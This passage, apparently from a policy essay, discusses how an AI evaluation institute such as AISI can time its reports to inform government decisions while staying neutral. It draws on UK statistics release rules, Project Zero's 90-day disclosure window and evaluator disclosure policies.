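| Planned adaptation | Years | Potentially the highest | Needed | Miss the review date or cut the research budget |

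An institute without legal powers, such as AISI, can use the first three methods immediately, and they work well together. Regular testing gives it recent results, so it can prepare an interim finding when a decision comes up unexpectedly. It then needs backward planning mainly for the slow, expensive studies it can run only a few times a year.

A minister can set aside even a well-timed report. Triggers and planned adaptation address this problem, but someone with authority has to commit to them. Once a law specifies the response or the date of a review, ignoring the evidence means breaking or changing the law, and people outside the government can notice and sometimes sue. Triggers suit dangers that a single test can measure fairly well, while planned adaptation is better for slower questions, such as whether a reporting rule is worth its cost.

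### Timing and neutrality

An evaluator who times a report to influence a decision may look like a campaigner. If AISI published an alarming result the day before a vote, opponents of the bill could reasonably ask whether it would have rushed to publish a reassuring one. Officials give more weight to messengers they consider neutral, so this suspicion could reduce the influence of AISI's later reports. A government institute has the added difficulty that its own minister may be a party to the dispute.

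Publishing without regard to the calendar isn't neutral either, because a report that comes out the day after a vote helps whoever wanted to decide without it. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, argue more generally that "evaluation is never neutral", because evaluators have to choose what to test, how to measure it and what counts as a good result. Evaluators can't use timing to favour a side if they choose the date before seeing the result. Someone who plans a report for a committee's deadline before testing begins doesn't yet know which side the result will help.

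Under the UK's statistical code, producers of official statistics should announce release dates in advance, and normally give the exact day at least four weeks ahead, so ministers can't hold back bad unemployment figures until after an election. In 2017 the Office for National Statistics stopped giving ministers its figures the day before publication. An AI institute could similarly announce a report's date when it starts testing, and publish a short explanation if it misses that date. It could also send the report to supporters and opponents of a bill at the same time.

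Developers' requests for time to fix problems make fixed dates harder to keep. OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time for fixes before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). The request is sensible when a report would help attackers, but an open-ended period would let a company delay a finding until after a vote. Google's Project Zero, which looks for security flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw. It reported in 2020 that they fixed nearly 98% of flaws in time. For AI, the period could vary with the danger, as long as evaluators set it before they know what they will find.

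Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* separates security vulnerabilities, which an attacker could exploit and a developer can fix, from most problems with a model's behaviour. It gives developers advance notice of the vulnerabilities. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard requires evaluators to publish and follow a policy of this kind.

An urgent danger would still justify publishing ahead of schedule, and the evaluator should define in advance what counts as urgent. If it publishes early, it should give its reasons, so that outsiders can check over the years whether it ever published reassuring results early when a decision depended on them.
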